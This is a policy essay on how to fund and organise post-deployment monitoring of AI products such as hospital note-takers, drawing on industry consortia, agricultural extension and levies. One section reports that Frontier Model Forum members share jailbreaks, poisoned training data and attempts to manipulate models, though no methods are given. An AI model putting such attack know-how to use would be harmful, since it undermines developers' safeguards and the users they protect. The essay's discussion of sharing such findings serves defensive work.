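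Pooled data also does nothing unless somebody acts on it. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing 67 people. Safety data had already shown repeated close encounters between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport, but the FAA did not analyse it sufficiently or act in time, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*. Investigators also partly blamed poor data sharing between the FAA and the Defense Department, FedScoop reports. A consortium's rules should therefore specify who must respond to a warning, and by when.

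AI developers have weaker reasons to share than airlines do. A developer whose note-taker handles 3 million consultations a month collects 30,000 in about seven hours, so it doesn't need its rivals' data to reach a large sample, though it does need hospitals to report what happened to the patients. Developers also compete on the model itself, and a detailed account of a failure may show rivals how the product works. Their interests are closest on attacks, because someone who has broken one company's safeguards can try the same method on another's.

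Hospitals are much more like airlines than AI developers are. They buy similar products, each sees too few cases to learn much alone, and they rarely attract patients by having a safer AI note-taker. A funder who wants to learn about deployment should therefore expect more from a consortium of deployers than from one of developers, with developers supplying data on how often their products are used.

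### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its director listed them in testimony to Congress, Meserole (2026). In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, described in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

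- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it;
- capabilities of concern, such as helping to make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, or acting autonomously in ways that could do large-scale harm.

Members' experts and lawyers had spent a year settling the scope. Sharing is voluntary and limited to members.

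A year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* said that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve legitimate or dangerous purposes. The update gives no count of what members shared and no example of a model that changed as a result. A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the full agreement isn't public either. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether all six firms contribute or one provides most of the material.

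*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a slide deck the Forum presented at a NIST workshop on 14 May, distinguishes continuous sharing among many parties from formal reports to an authority after an incident. The Forum takes no part in compulsory reporting, and it warned against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a duty to report. The concern is fair, because engineers will say less to their peers if any conversation might trigger a legal deadline. But a firm shouldn't be able to avoid a report by calling an incident "shared information". Under the rules, sharing should neither create a reporting duty nor satisfy one.

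The agreement leaves out most ordinary deployment. Its stated purpose is to manage major risks to national security and public safety, and no hospital or bank belongs to the Forum. It covers flaws that compromise a model's "intended functionality", which might be stretched to include an allergy the model invented. But none of the three categories specifically covers usage counts, evidence on how staff adapt to a tool, or error rates for different groups of patients. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other leading AI developers.

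### The Coalition for Health AI

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American nonprofit, is closer to the people who use AI. Its members, about 3,000 in all, include hospitals, technology firms and patient advocates, according to *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* in Becker's Hospital Review. CHAI says three-quarters of its members describe themselves as industry.

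CHAI's founding health systems, including Duke, Mayo Clinic, Stanford and Johns Hopkins, pledged $1.25 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. Some start-ups give CHAI a share of their revenue instead of paying a membership fee, and foundations also support it.

In late 2023, CHAI's leaders proposed their most ambitious plan, a network of about 30 laboratories to test AI products before hospitals bought them. In October 2024, members were still asking who would pay for the tests and how poorer hospitals would get the results. The plan collapsed in early 2025, though CHAI didn't announce a change of direction until June. Its chief executive, Brian Anderson, now calls the idea a misstep, because doctors and nurses were more interested in monitoring products after deployment. One of the best-resourced hospitals in the country was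 already spending millions of dollars a year overseeing a handful of models.

CHAI has produced guidance and standard forms, such as a "model card" for describing an AI product. CHAI says it released a playbook in October 2026 for hospitals taking on new AI tools. More than 1,000 people take part in its working groups, but CHAI (2026) reported only about 220 downloads of the groups' publications in roughly the first ten weeks of 2026. It has also announced a registry of AI outcomes, which could provide pooled findings, but Fierce Healthcare describes no results from it.

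Start-ups and their investors worried from the beginning that the laboratories would unfairly benefit whoever ran them (Reader, 2024). In October 2025 two senior federal health officials accused CHAI of acting as a "quasi-regulatory" body, and one called it a potential "cartel" that could pressure start-ups to join. Microsoft and Amazon then left. Anderson says that no hospitals left and that CHAI never wanted to be a gatekeeper. An executive who had worked closely with CHAI complained instead that it had brought together a large, motivated group but had "thus far failed to deliver".

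### Writing the rules

| | Members | Who pays | What members contribute | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH | 14 US chip makers at first | Members and the government, about half each | Money and engineers | Better equipment, at first after a delay |
| ASIAS | More than 275 aviation organisations | Free to members that share data | Flight data and safety reports | Safety recommendations |
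| Frontier Model Forum | Six AI developers | Industry | Whatever they choose to share | Some publications |
| CHAI | About 3,000 hospitals, firms and others | Hospitals, start-ups and foundations | Money and time in working groups | Guidance and forms |

The founders first have to decide who may join. A consortium for AI note-takers needs both developers and hospitals, because each holds only part of the evidence. SEMATECH, the US semiconductor consortium, admitted only American-owned firms and turned away Hitachi's US subsidiary. A safety consortium has less reason to exclude foreign firms, since their products can harm patients just as easily. If a large membership makes members reluctant to speak openly, a small working group can handle the most sensitive findings.

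Fees can keep out small firms that the rules would admit. SEMATECH charged 1% of a firm's chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A firm with sales of $20 million would have paid 5%, and one with sales of $5 billion only 0.3%. Small firms complained about this, and said they couldn't spare their best engineers for a year. A safety consortium could instead charge a percentage with no minimum, or accept data instead of a fee, as ASIAS does. A public funder could pay for staff time at small hospitals. A compulsory levy would go further, because firms couldn't stay out. Members also need a say in how the consortium spends their money. Three firms had left SEMATECH by 1993, complaining that it had shifted from developing manufacturing processes to giving grants to equipment makers.

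The rules on what members must share matter more than how much they pay. If members choose which findings to submit, they'll leave out the embarrassing ones. A better rule requires every member to report routine monthly figures, such as how many notes each version of the AI drafted, how many of those clinicians corrected and how many had confirmed serious errors. An auditor can check a sample. Some knowledge is hard to put in a spreadsheet, though. Several SEMATECH executives said that technology spread most easily through personal contact, and firms lent SEMATECH about 220 of its 400 technical staff. A safety consortium could borrow a few hospital analysts in the same way.

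Members are more likely to entrust their data to an independent body than to a rival. Airlines, for example, entrust theirs to MITRE. Alternatively, hospitals could keep their own records and each run the same query on them, as the FDA's data partners do in Sentinel. Either way, the consortium should publish averages only when several members contribute. With just two contributors, each could work out the other's figure from the average and its own.

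The consortium also needs rules on what information can be shared outside the group. In August 2025 the FAA proposed to protect information that companies give to the successor to ASIAS's board, because companies would be reluctant to share it if the public could obtain it. Under the *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team* (2025), the FAA could still release anonymous summaries, and the protection wouldn't cover crimes, falsified records or reckless conduct. But it would cover information about which companies had adopted a recommended safety measure. That goes too far for a publicly funded consortium, which should at least tell taxpayers what share of its members fixed a known fault.

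SEMATECH's experience suggests keeping any head start for members short. Equipment makers originally had to wait a year before selling non-members any machine developed with its help. Non-members and the equipment makers objected so strongly that SEMATECH suspended the rule in 1991. Members kept the right to buy first, which still put them six to nine months ahead. A safety consortium could give members similar early access to software that detects errors, but tell everyone about the errors immediately.

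### Staying within competition law

Competition law bars rivals from fixing prices, dividing up customers or agreeing to restrict output, but it allows some joint projects. Congress loosened the restrictions on joint research in 1984, three years before SEMATECH began. Because a safety consortium brings rivals into regular contact, their lawyers may still tell them to say little.

The American debate in late 2026 is mostly about slowing AI development, which is legally much riskier than sharing findings. A lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). AI companies have also sought a broad exemption that would allow such an agreement. The Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep out competitors, judging by Law360's headline,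 *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked experts about agreements to slow or coordinate releases, and they were also wary. Almost nobody wanted Congress to write an exemption, but many wanted guidance from regulators, such as letters reviewing a specific plan. One warned that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition. If experts think existing law can handle even joint slowdowns, a consortium that only shares error rates and fixes should have a much easier time. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

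Uncertainty about antitrust law can still deter companies. Just Security notes that official opinions often take months, which is too long when companies face an urgent threat. Its example is distillation, in which a rival copies a model by training another on its outputs. It says fear of antitrust law has discouraged a coordinated response.

A bill introduced in July 2026 would protect companies that share information about such attacks (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). The companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action (summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, 2026). If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only for security (PolicyRisk, 2026). Price-fixing would stay illegal. The bill is about security threats, so it would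 do little for a hospital consortium studying invented allergies.

A consortium can avoid most of the antitrust risk through its own rules. Members can tell one another that an AI note-taker records nonexistent penicillin allergies and how to test for the error. They shouldn't discuss prices, customers or release dates, and each should decide for itself whether to keep using the product. A lawyer should approve the agenda. The founders should request an official review before the consortium starts, when a wait of several months does the least harm.

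### Whether consortia serve incumbents

Critics say that large firms use consortia to write rules that suit them. The Frontier Model Forum has no start-up members, and SEMATECH's largest members reputedly had more say over its research. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now reportedly plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would have no government oversight. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), it would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, but the plan stalled within the Trump administration.

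A consortium should include the biggest developers because they hold most of the data, and without them it would miss most of what happens to the most widely used models. Their data is also the usual argument for letting them run the consortium, but they can supply it without being in charge. Airlines hold flight data, for example, but MITRE analyses it, and the successor to ASIAS's board has one chair from industry and one from government.

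The charge is much stronger when a consortium decides which products are acceptable. A start-up loses little when its rivals exchange warnings, provided it receives them too, but it could lose its customers if those rivals ran the laboratory that tests its product. Most early objections to CHAI concerned its planned laboratories. A public funder can avoid much of this problem by paying for shared findings and leaving certification to a body the members don't control. As a condition of its grant, it can also require that small firms have seats on the board and that everyone has free access to the warnings.

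## How to get findings into use: evidence from agricultural extension

Even if a consortium warned every hospital in the country that an AI note-taker invents penicillin allergies, a small hospital where nobody understands the system might change nothing. Farming faced the same problem more than a century ago. Governments responded with extension, a publicly supported service that brings research findings to farmers and farmers' problems back to researchers. Economists have spent decades trying to measure its effects.

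### Many small farms, each with its own soil

About a third of Americans farmed full time in 1914, according to Modern Farmer's *Extension Agents* (2016). A typical farm was too small to fund research into seeds or pests, and its owner couldn't have stopped the neighbours from copying the results. Soil and weather vary from one farm to the next, so somebody also had to work out what a general finding meant for a particular field.

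The United States funded agricultural research before it funded advice to farmers. The Hatch Act of 1887 gave the states federal money for agricultural experiment stations, mostly at public colleges. The Smith-Lever Act of 1914 paid for advisers, called extension agents, at the same colleges. It gave each state a small fixed sum and required equal funding from within the state for the rest. There were still about 14,000 agents in 2016, when only 2% of Americans farmed for a living.

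An equal federal match halves what the state pays for the service. Suppose an adviser costs $100,000 a year and brings $60,000 of benefit to the home state and another $60,000 to farmers in other states. The state wouldn't pay $100,000 for a $60,000 benefit, but it would pay $50,000. A one-for-one match therefore works best when about half the benefit goes to other states. If nearly all of it stays at home, the state already has reason to pay, and the match mostly shifts the cost to federal taxpayers.

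Some advice needs no public money. Anderson and Feder (2004), in *Agricultural Extension*, point out that an adviser can sell a fertiliser recommendation for one field, because other farmers have little use for it, and that seed companies will explain their own seeds. General advice, such as which crops to plant in which order, spreads to farmers who haven't paid for it. Anderson and Feder would have governments pay only where markets and voluntary groups both fail, and even then would prefer that governments hire private advisers.

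### Insuring the first user

The American service grew out of a demonstration in Texas. After a run of poor harvests, the president of a local railway invited Seaman Knapp of the US Department of Agriculture to speak in Terrell in 1903, The Houston Post (1919) recalled. The boll weevil, a beetle that eats cotton, was then spreading across the South. Knapp persuaded local businessmen to raise $900 to cover any crop losses, and a farmer, Walter Porter, agreed to farm 70 acres as Knapp instructed, according to the Saddle and Sirloin Portrait Foundation's *Seaman Asahel Knapp*. *The first USDA farm demonstration in the U.S. happened near Terrell*, on the local history site Texas Porch, gives the guarantee as $1,000 and reports that Porter's cotton output nearly doubled. The department later hired several demonstration agents in the region.

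The people who provided the guarantee stood to gain if the method spread, because railways that carry cotton and shops that sell to cotton farmers profit from good harvests on any farm. Without the guarantee, Porter alone would have borne any loss on his farm.

A guarantee can also be much cheaper than a grant. Suppose a small hospital is considering a new way of checking AI notes. It sees an 80% chance of saving £50,000 and a 20% chance of wasting £100,000 of staff time. On average it would gain £20,000, but a hospital without reserves may refuse the risk. A funder that promised to cover the loss would pay £20,000 on average, while a grant large enough to remove the same risk would cost £100,000 every time.

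A guarantee also gives the user less reason to be careful. Porter had to follow Knapp's instructions, and a funder could similarly require the hospital to follow a set procedure. The guarantee should cover wasted staff time and the cost of going back to the old system, but not the hospital's liability to patients, because covering that would give the hospital less reason to protect them.

One farm in one season is weak evidence that Knapp's methods worked, because the weather may have been good and Porter may have been an unusually good farmer. But the demonstration was meant to persuade other farmers, so it had to be on land like theirs. The Marlin Democrat's *Two Demonstration Farms* (1904) reported that when an official proposed a demonstration farm near Marlin, Texas, the next year, those at the meeting asked for two, one on each of the area's main soils. A funder showing hospitals how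 to monitor an AI note-taker might likewise need one demonstration in a city teaching hospital and another in a rural hospital.

Local funders soon paid for advice as well as insurance. In 1906, businessmen in Tyler, Texas, asked Knapp for a full-time agent and agreed to pay part of the salary, according to a timeline from AgriLife, the Texas A&M agricultural service.

Better evidence for supporting first users comes from Mozambique, where Carter, Laajaj and Yang studied a temporary subsidy for improved seed and fertiliser. Maize farmers who received it adopted the new methods, harvested more, and kept the gains after the subsidy ended. Adoption and harvests also rose among farmers in their social networks. These spillovers, which an evaluation of only the subsidised farmers would have missed, made up the vast majority of the total gain.

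### Why farmers experiment too little

Foster and Rosenzweig (1995), in *Learning by Doing and Learning from Others*, followed rural Indian households during the Green Revolution, when high-yielding seeds first reached them. Not knowing how to manage the seeds was a significant barrier to planting them. Profits from the seeds rose with a farmer's own experience and with that of the neighbours. But farmers deciding whether to plant did not fully take into account what the rest of the village would learn from their planting.

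The model behind the study shows how large the neglected benefit can be. Olken (2008) sets it out for MIT students in *Technology Lecture 1*. Each farmer has to guess the best way to use the seed, and loses money in proportion to the uncertainty in that guess. In simplified form, the expected loss is proportional to 1/(ρ + ρ₀S + ρᵥN). Here ρ measures what the farmer knows at the start, S is the number of seasons the farmer has grown the seed, and N is the number of seasons of neighbours' crops the farmer has watched. The weight ρ₀ measures how much the farmer learns from each season of growing the seed, and ρᵥ measures how much the farmer learns from each season of a neighbour's crop, which is less because the farmer sees it less clearly.

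Suppose ρ and ρ₀ are both 1, ρᵥ is 0.25, and a farmer with no experience loses 100 rupees an acre through misuse.

1. After one season of growing the seed, the loss falls to 50 rupees. After a second season it falls to 33, so the first season teaches the most.
2. A neighbour who only watches that first season would lose 80 rupees instead of 100.
3. If 20 neighbours watch, each with an acre to plant next year, they gain 400 rupees between them, while the farmer who went first gains 50.

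If the first trial costs 100 rupees, no farmer will go first for a gain of 50, even though the village as a whole would gain 450. Olken reports that farmers in the study were less likely to adopt the seeds when their neighbours owned more livestock and irrigation, assets that made those neighbours more likely to try the seeds. Foster and Rosenzweig interpret this as free riding. In their simulations, learning from neighbours raised profits but slowed adoption.

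Neighbours share the same rain, so it is hard to be sure that they cause one another's success. A village's experience with the new seeds shouldn't help farmers who never planted them, so the researchers checked whether it appeared to. It did in a simple comparison across farms, but not when they followed the same farms over time. That supports their method without ruling out every other explanation.

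In some places farmers learn little from each other. Olken describes Kenyan trials in which researchers set up fertiliser demonstration plots on randomly chosen farms. The farmers who hosted plots were later 10 to 17 percentage points more likely to use fertiliser. Friends whom the researchers invited to discuss the results responded about as strongly at first, but the effect faded sooner. Other neighbours didn't respond. Only 46% of farmers could say what their neighbours had planted. CDEP's *Barriers to Social Learning Among Smallholder Farms* (2022), from a research centre at Columbia University, cites similar results from other settings.

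Hospitals are in a worse position than these farmers, who can see a neighbour's maize just by walking past. No one outside a hospital can know its rate of wrong notes unless the hospital counts the errors and shares the figure.

### What a bag of seed changed in Malawi

If farmers don't pass on what they know, a funder can pay them to. *Social Learning and Communication* (BenYishay and Mobarak 2014) tested this in 168 Malawian villages. More than half of the government extension service's field posts were vacant, and there were about 2,450 households for each worker in the study. The researchers promoted pit planting, in which farmers sow maize in manured pits instead of along ridges, and a form of composting.

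They randomly assigned the villages to four groups. J-PAL's *Promoting Sustainable Farming Practices in Malawi* gives the size of each group. In 25 villages, a government extension worker taught the technique. In 50, the worker trained one "lead farmer", usually better educated and with more land, to teach it. In 45, the worker trained five "peer farmers" whom villagers considered ordinary. The other 48 villages received no training. In half the villages in each teaching group, the teachers could earn a reward if other villagers' knowledge improved in the first year and if more of them used the technique in the second. Extension workers could earn a bicycle, lead farmers fertiliser, and peer farmers a package of legume seeds each. The rewards were worth about $80 per village in total in every group.

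Peer farmers barely learned the techniques themselves without the reward, but with it they scored as well as lead farmers on a test. The share who held a training session or demonstration was 81% with the reward and 39% without it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more common each technique became in villages with rewards than in villages without any training.

| Who taught, with a reward | Pit planting, 2014 paper | Pit planting, J-PAL | Composting, 2014 paper | Composting, J-PAL |
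|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension worker | 5.5 | No increase | 19.0 | 12.6 |
| One lead farmer | 6.3 | 7 | 14.4 | 27.5 |
| Five peer farmers | 10.2 | 14 | 26.1 | 39.1 |

The two accounts differ on the size of the effects and on whether extension workers or lead farmers were better at spreading composting, but peer farmers did best in both. Without rewards, peer farmers had almost no effect on pit planting, which about 1% of farmers used in villages without training. The published version, *Social Learning and Incentives for Experimentation and Communication* (BenYishay and Mobarak, 2019), still concludes that teachers' own adoption and effort respond to incentives.

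The figures for extension workers are the least reliable, since only about a dozen of their villages had rewards. In the first year, villagers taught by unrewarded extension workers learned more than those taught by rewarded ones. The researchers called this surprising, and the difference mostly disappeared when they measured adoption. The harvest figures are also uncertain. Offering rewards to peer farmers in the pit-planting districts raised average maize yields by 11% to 18%, but one calculation implies that a farmer who adopted pit planting gained 5,020 kg a hectare, three times the average harvest before the trial.

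Peer farmers were most persuasive when their farms were about the same size as their listeners'. Lead farmers had more social contacts and villagers trusted them more, yet they convinced fewer people. The reward did not make peer farmers less credible, as villagers rated those who could earn it as more honest and knowledgeable. For AI, this suggests that a nurse from one small hospital may teach another small hospital more than an expert from a famous one would, if somebody pays for the nurse's time.

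The second-year reward shouldn't carry over unchanged, because it paid for adoption. A nurse paid whenever another hospital adopted an AI product would in effect be selling it. The first-year reward is a better model. Payment would depend on whether staff at the other hospital could afterwards find the errors in a set of sample notes.

### How much the returns shrink on inspection

Public agricultural research and extension (advice to farmers) have a reputation for high returns. Anderson and Feder cite a review of 289 studies with a median annual return of 58% for extension, 49% for research and 36% for the two combined. The combined figure is the lowest, though one would expect it to lie between the other two. The studies cover different programmes, so this proves nothing by itself, but it would make sense if studies of either one alone credited it with gains that came from the other.

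In *Re-examining the Reported Rates of Return to Food and Agricultural Research*, Hurley, Rao and Pardey (2014) reviewed 2,242 evaluations from 372 studies and recalculated the median return as 9.8% a year, down from 39%. The original figure was hard to believe, since a dollar growing at 39% a year becomes about $19,500 after 30 years, compared with about $16.50 at 9.8%.

Most of the studies used the internal rate of return, the interest rate at which a project's benefits exactly repay its costs. The money grows at this rate only if people can reinvest every benefit at the same high rate, though readers tend to assume it always does. Suppose a $100 project yields $39 a year for 30 years, an internal rate of return of 39%. If farmers can reinvest each year's $39 at only 10%, they end up with about $6,400, which is what $100 would become at 14.9% a year.

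Rao, Hurley and Pardey later used a larger collection of studies in *Recalibrating the reported returns to agricultural R&D* and put the median return at 16.4%, with benefits worth 5.4 times costs. They assumed a discount rate of 10% and a 30-year project. A project that broke even under those assumptions would return 10%, about six points less than the median. Hurley and colleagues think even the lower estimate of 9.8% is high enough to question the cuts that many countries have made to public farm research.

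These corrections fix the arithmetic but not the selection bias, which can inflate estimated returns. Anderson and Feder note that agents can visit only a few farmers and tend to choose those with larger, better-equipped farms, who are also the most likely to ask for advice. Suppose these farmers would harvest 2,400 kg a hectare without help, while others harvest 2,000. If advice adds 100 kg, a simple comparison of the two groups would put the gain at 500 kg.

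Researchers may also choose to study programmes that already look successful. If ten programmes cost $1 million each, and two return $5 million each while the rest return nothing, the ten together break even. A researcher who evaluated only the two successes would report benefits of five times the cost.

Early evaluations in Kenya found remarkably high returns to agricultural extension, but a later one with improved data found no measurable effect on farmers' efficiency or crop yields. A broader review, *Interventions to promote technology adoption in firms*, examined 47 studies of programmes meant to get farms to adopt new technology and found positive, statistically significant effects in 20. The other 27 programmes may still have had effects too small for their studies to detect.

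At the national level, the causes are harder still to separate. *The Drivers of U.S. Agricultural Productivity Growth*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, reports that American farm output per unit of input grew by an average of 1.42% a year from 1910 to 2007. It attributes much of this growth to research but warns that cause and effect are hard to disentangle. A funder can reasonably conclude that farm research has paid off overall. The case for any particular advisory service is much weaker, so a new service should include a comparison group from the start.

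### Why the World Bank's advisers disappeared

Between 1975 and 1995, the World Bank promoted a system called "training and visit" in more than 70 countries. Extension agents received training every two weeks in a few key messages, then visited selected "contact farmers" on a fixed schedule. Those farmers were supposed to teach the rest. Supervisors could check whether each visit took place. The system cost 25% to 40% more than the services it replaced.

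It worked in some places at first. A study in the Indian state of Haryana found higher yields after three years, but longer studies in Pakistan and Kenya found no significant effect. Agents often had nothing new to say after two weeks, and farmers lost interest. Once the World Bank stopped paying, many countries went back to their earlier budgets, and most of the new services collapsed.

Anderson and Feder trace much of the trouble to the difficulty of showing what advice achieves. A good harvest may be due to rain, prices or a neighbour's tip, so managers count visits, staff and money spent instead. Agents who give poor advice face no penalty, because only farmers can judge the advice and they have no say over agents' pay. Some agents spent their time on better-paid work, such as selling farm supplies on commission. Governments also gave agents paperwork, which supervisors found easier to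 check than advice.

The same difficulty makes budgets fragile. A minister can point to a bridge or an irrigation canal, but not to a mistake that a farmer didn't make. Salaries are hard to reduce, so governments cut field visits first. If salaries take 80% of the budget and field visits 20%, a 15% cut that spares salaries removes three-quarters of the visits. In one sample of World Bank projects, more than 70% had "unlikely" or "uncertain" prospects of lasting.

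Advice is also of little use when farmers can't act on it. Ethiopia expanded its extension service at a cost of more than 1% of national income, and the expansion "has simply not paid off", according to IGC's *Neighbours and extension Agents in Ethiopia*. The agents had made a difference early on, but shortages of improved seed had probably become a bigger obstacle than farmers' lack of knowledge.

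Other designs solved some of these problems and created others. Putting agents under local government brought them closer to farmers but also made it easier for politicians to use them in election campaigns. Farmer field schools, which are intensive season-long courses, gave trainers a fixed curriculum that supervisors could verify. They were expensive, and a study in Indonesia found no significant effect on yields or pesticide use. Anderson and Feder are more hopeful about letting groups of farmers hire their own advisers, because an adviser who wastes their time can lose the contract. Poor farmers may buy too little advice this way, partly because they can't judge its value beforehand, so governments often subsidise them.

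### An extension service for hospitals that use AI

The United States has already adapted extension to medical software. Under a 2009 law, the federal government funded 62 regional extension centres to help small medical practices and rural hospitals adopt electronic health records. It paid the centres when a practice signed up, again when the practice began using a records system, and again when it met federal standards for using the system well. This tied the advisers' income to what their clients did, which training and visit never did. But the final payment depended on use of the software, not on patients' health, and the grants were temporary, as the World Bank's had been.

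A similar service for AI would focus on work that vendors have little reason to do. Vendors will teach clinicians how to use a note-taker's features, but an independent adviser could tell a hospital how competing products perform, strike a clause that forbids testing from a contract, or recommend not buying anything. The adviser could also show staff how to check a random sample of notes each month and record the product's version in every note. This would help with a problem in MHRA's AI Airlock, where lessons from testing were slow to become guidance that others could use.

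Advisers should also carry problems from users back to researchers. American agents work within universities that do agricultural research, but in most developing countries researchers belong to separate organisations and give little weight to what agents tell them. If four hospitals report that an AI note-taker confuses two medicines, an adviser who works alongside researchers can have someone test for the fault within days, while one employed by a separate agency may only be able to file a report.

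A service like this needn't be large. If 1,000 small hospitals each need eight days of help a year, and an adviser works 220 days, the service needs about 37 advisers. At £100,000 each, including overheads, they would cost £3.7 million a year, or £3,700 per hospital. Video calls would reduce travel, although an adviser who never visits may not notice that clinicians sign their notes without reading them.

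To keep the advisers answerable to hospitals, a funder could give each small hospital a voucher for eight days of advice from any approved adviser. Large hospitals could pay for their own advice. The advisers shouldn't take commissions from vendors, and the funder shouldn't judge them by how many visits they make. It could instead randomise the order in which hospitals first receive help, plant errors in practice notes at all of them, and compare how many errors clinicians catch at hospitals that have had help and those still waiting. This would show within the first year whether the advisers make a difference, which is the kind of evidence farm advisers usually lacked when their budgets came up for renewal.

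### How AI differs from crops

Knapp's advice about cotton was still useful the next spring. But if an AI note-taker changes every month and an adviser visits twice a year, the latest advice is on average three months and three versions old. Advisers should therefore teach habits that outlast a version, such as how to sample notes and when to stop using a product, and put warnings about particular faults in a bulletin that they can update daily. Rapid change also helps the service. Anderson and Feder find that advice does most good when a technology is new. The World Bank's advisers ran out of new things to teach, which is unlikely to happen to AI advisers.

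Farmers and hospitals differ even more in their control over the product. A farmer who learned a better planting method could use it without asking the seed merchant, but a hospital usually can't alter the model behind its AI note-taker, and a few vendors supply most of the market. When the product is at fault, persuading one vendor to fix it can protect all of its customers at once, whereas visiting 1,000 hospitals would only teach them to work around the fault. A service that represented many small hospitals would have more influence over vendors than any of them has alone, and should use that influence to ask for fixes, error counts and notice of updates.

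Finally, a farmer who followed bad advice lost part of the crop and knew it by harvest time, so farm advisers could rely on farmers to abandon methods that failed. When a hospital uses AI badly, its patients bear much of the harm, and the hospital may never connect that harm with the software. AI advisers must therefore help hospitals measure what happens to patients before they can expect hospitals to abandon methods that fail.

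## How to divide the cost among taxpayers, developers, deployers and insurers

Advisers for 1,000 small hospitals would cost about £3.7 million a year, and pooling hospitals' records on AI would cost more. Suppose the two together cost £10 million a year. Three questions need separate answers: who hands over the money, who is worse off after prices adjust, and who decides what to study.

People who say that industry should pay usually mean that industry should bear the cost. A law can settle who hands over the money and who controls it, but who bears the cost depends on the market. If a government charges developers a fee to fund studies, for example, a public agency may choose the studies, and hospitals may bear most of the cost through higher prices.

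### What a 2% levy would do

A levy is a compulsory charge on an industry, spent on something the whole industry uses. Suppose deployers buy 1 million AI note-taker licences a year at £500 each. A 2% levy on that £500 million would raise the £10 million, or £10 a licence. Vendors could collect the levy and pass it to the programme, which would be easier than collecting it from each hospital because there are far fewer vendors.

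| Market | Price of a licence after the levy | Extra cost to deployers | Profit that vendors lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many vendors whose prices only just cover their costs | £510 | £10 million | None |
| Contracts that fix the price for several years | £500 | None | £10 million |
| One vendor, charged 2% of its revenue | £500 | None | £10 million |
| One vendor, charged £10 a licence | £505 | £5 million | £10 million |

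Vendors that only just cover their costs have to pass the levy on to hospitals or make a loss. The table assumes that hospitals will buy about as many licences at the higher price. Vendors with fixed-price contracts can't pass the levy on until those contracts come up for renewal.

The last two rows assume that an extra licence costs the vendor almost nothing and that each £1 added to the price reduces sales by 2,000. The vendor's revenue is highest at its current price of £500 a licence. A 2% levy on revenue doesn't change that, so the vendor keeps the same price and bears the whole levy. With a charge of £10 a licence, the vendor can avoid some of the charge by selling less. Its most profitable price rises to £505, and it sells 10,000 fewer licences. The vendor and its customers then lose about £15 million between them, while the programme receives slightly less than £10 million.

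A funder who wants vendors to bear the cost should therefore charge a percentage of revenue, especially if one or two vendors dominate. Real vendors also pay for computing each time someone uses their product. If computing cost £100 a licence, a single vendor would pass on about £1 of a £10 levy to customers.

Charging the levy to the hospital instead of the vendor makes little difference in the long run, because the two will renegotiate the price. But if the hospital is public and can't push the price down, taxpayers pay the levy. It then differs from an ordinary grant mainly because ministers can't quietly cut it in the next budget.

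Some deployers would avoid paying their share. A hospital that builds its own note-taker on a free model pays no vendor, and a vendor that bundles a note-taker with other software can assign most of the price to the other software. The law would need a rule for both cases.

### Five sources of money

| Source | Whom it charges first | How stable it is | Whether it ends free riding | Who gains influence |
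|---|---|---|---|---|
| General taxation | Taxpayers | Depends on each budget | Yes, within one country | Ministers |
| Fees on developers | A few large firms | Steady until the law needs renewing | Among the developers it covers | Developers, when they negotiate the terms |
| Levy on deployers | Everyone who buys the product | Rises and falls with the market | Among buyers in that country | The biggest payers, if votes follow money |
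| Insurance premiums | Insured firms | Can jump after large losses | Only if every firm must join the same insurer | Insurers, and firms that own one |
| Philanthropy | Donors | Lasts as long as the pledge | No | The donor |

Tax money also comes with influence. Officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the US government's AI safety centre, were supposed to work as an independent division of the Commerce Department. But they recently had to start reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A government that has promised voters rapid growth from AI may be no keener than a developer to hear about AI's failures.

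Fees on developers are easy to collect, but there are so few large developers that the budget would depend heavily on each one. If six firms shared the £10 million equally and one left the market, the programme would lose £1.7 million unless the others paid more. The regulator would know this when it negotiated fees with the firms, as the FDA negotiates user fees with drug companies. Revenue from a levy on thousands of deployers would depend less on any one payer.

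Donors can move faster than legislatures and can fund work that embarrasses both firms and ministers, but they also choose the subject. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia pledged computing resources worth $250 million over five years to British research on AI security, according to Insurance Journal's *Nvidia Pledges $250 Million to UK AI Safety Research* (2026). The resources are for testing the safety of AI agents. This is useful, but computing resources can't pay a nurse to compare AI notes with recordings of consultations. Nvidia also sells chips to the firms whose products researchers will be testing, and other chipmakers can still benefit from the research without contributing.

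### What farmers' levies show

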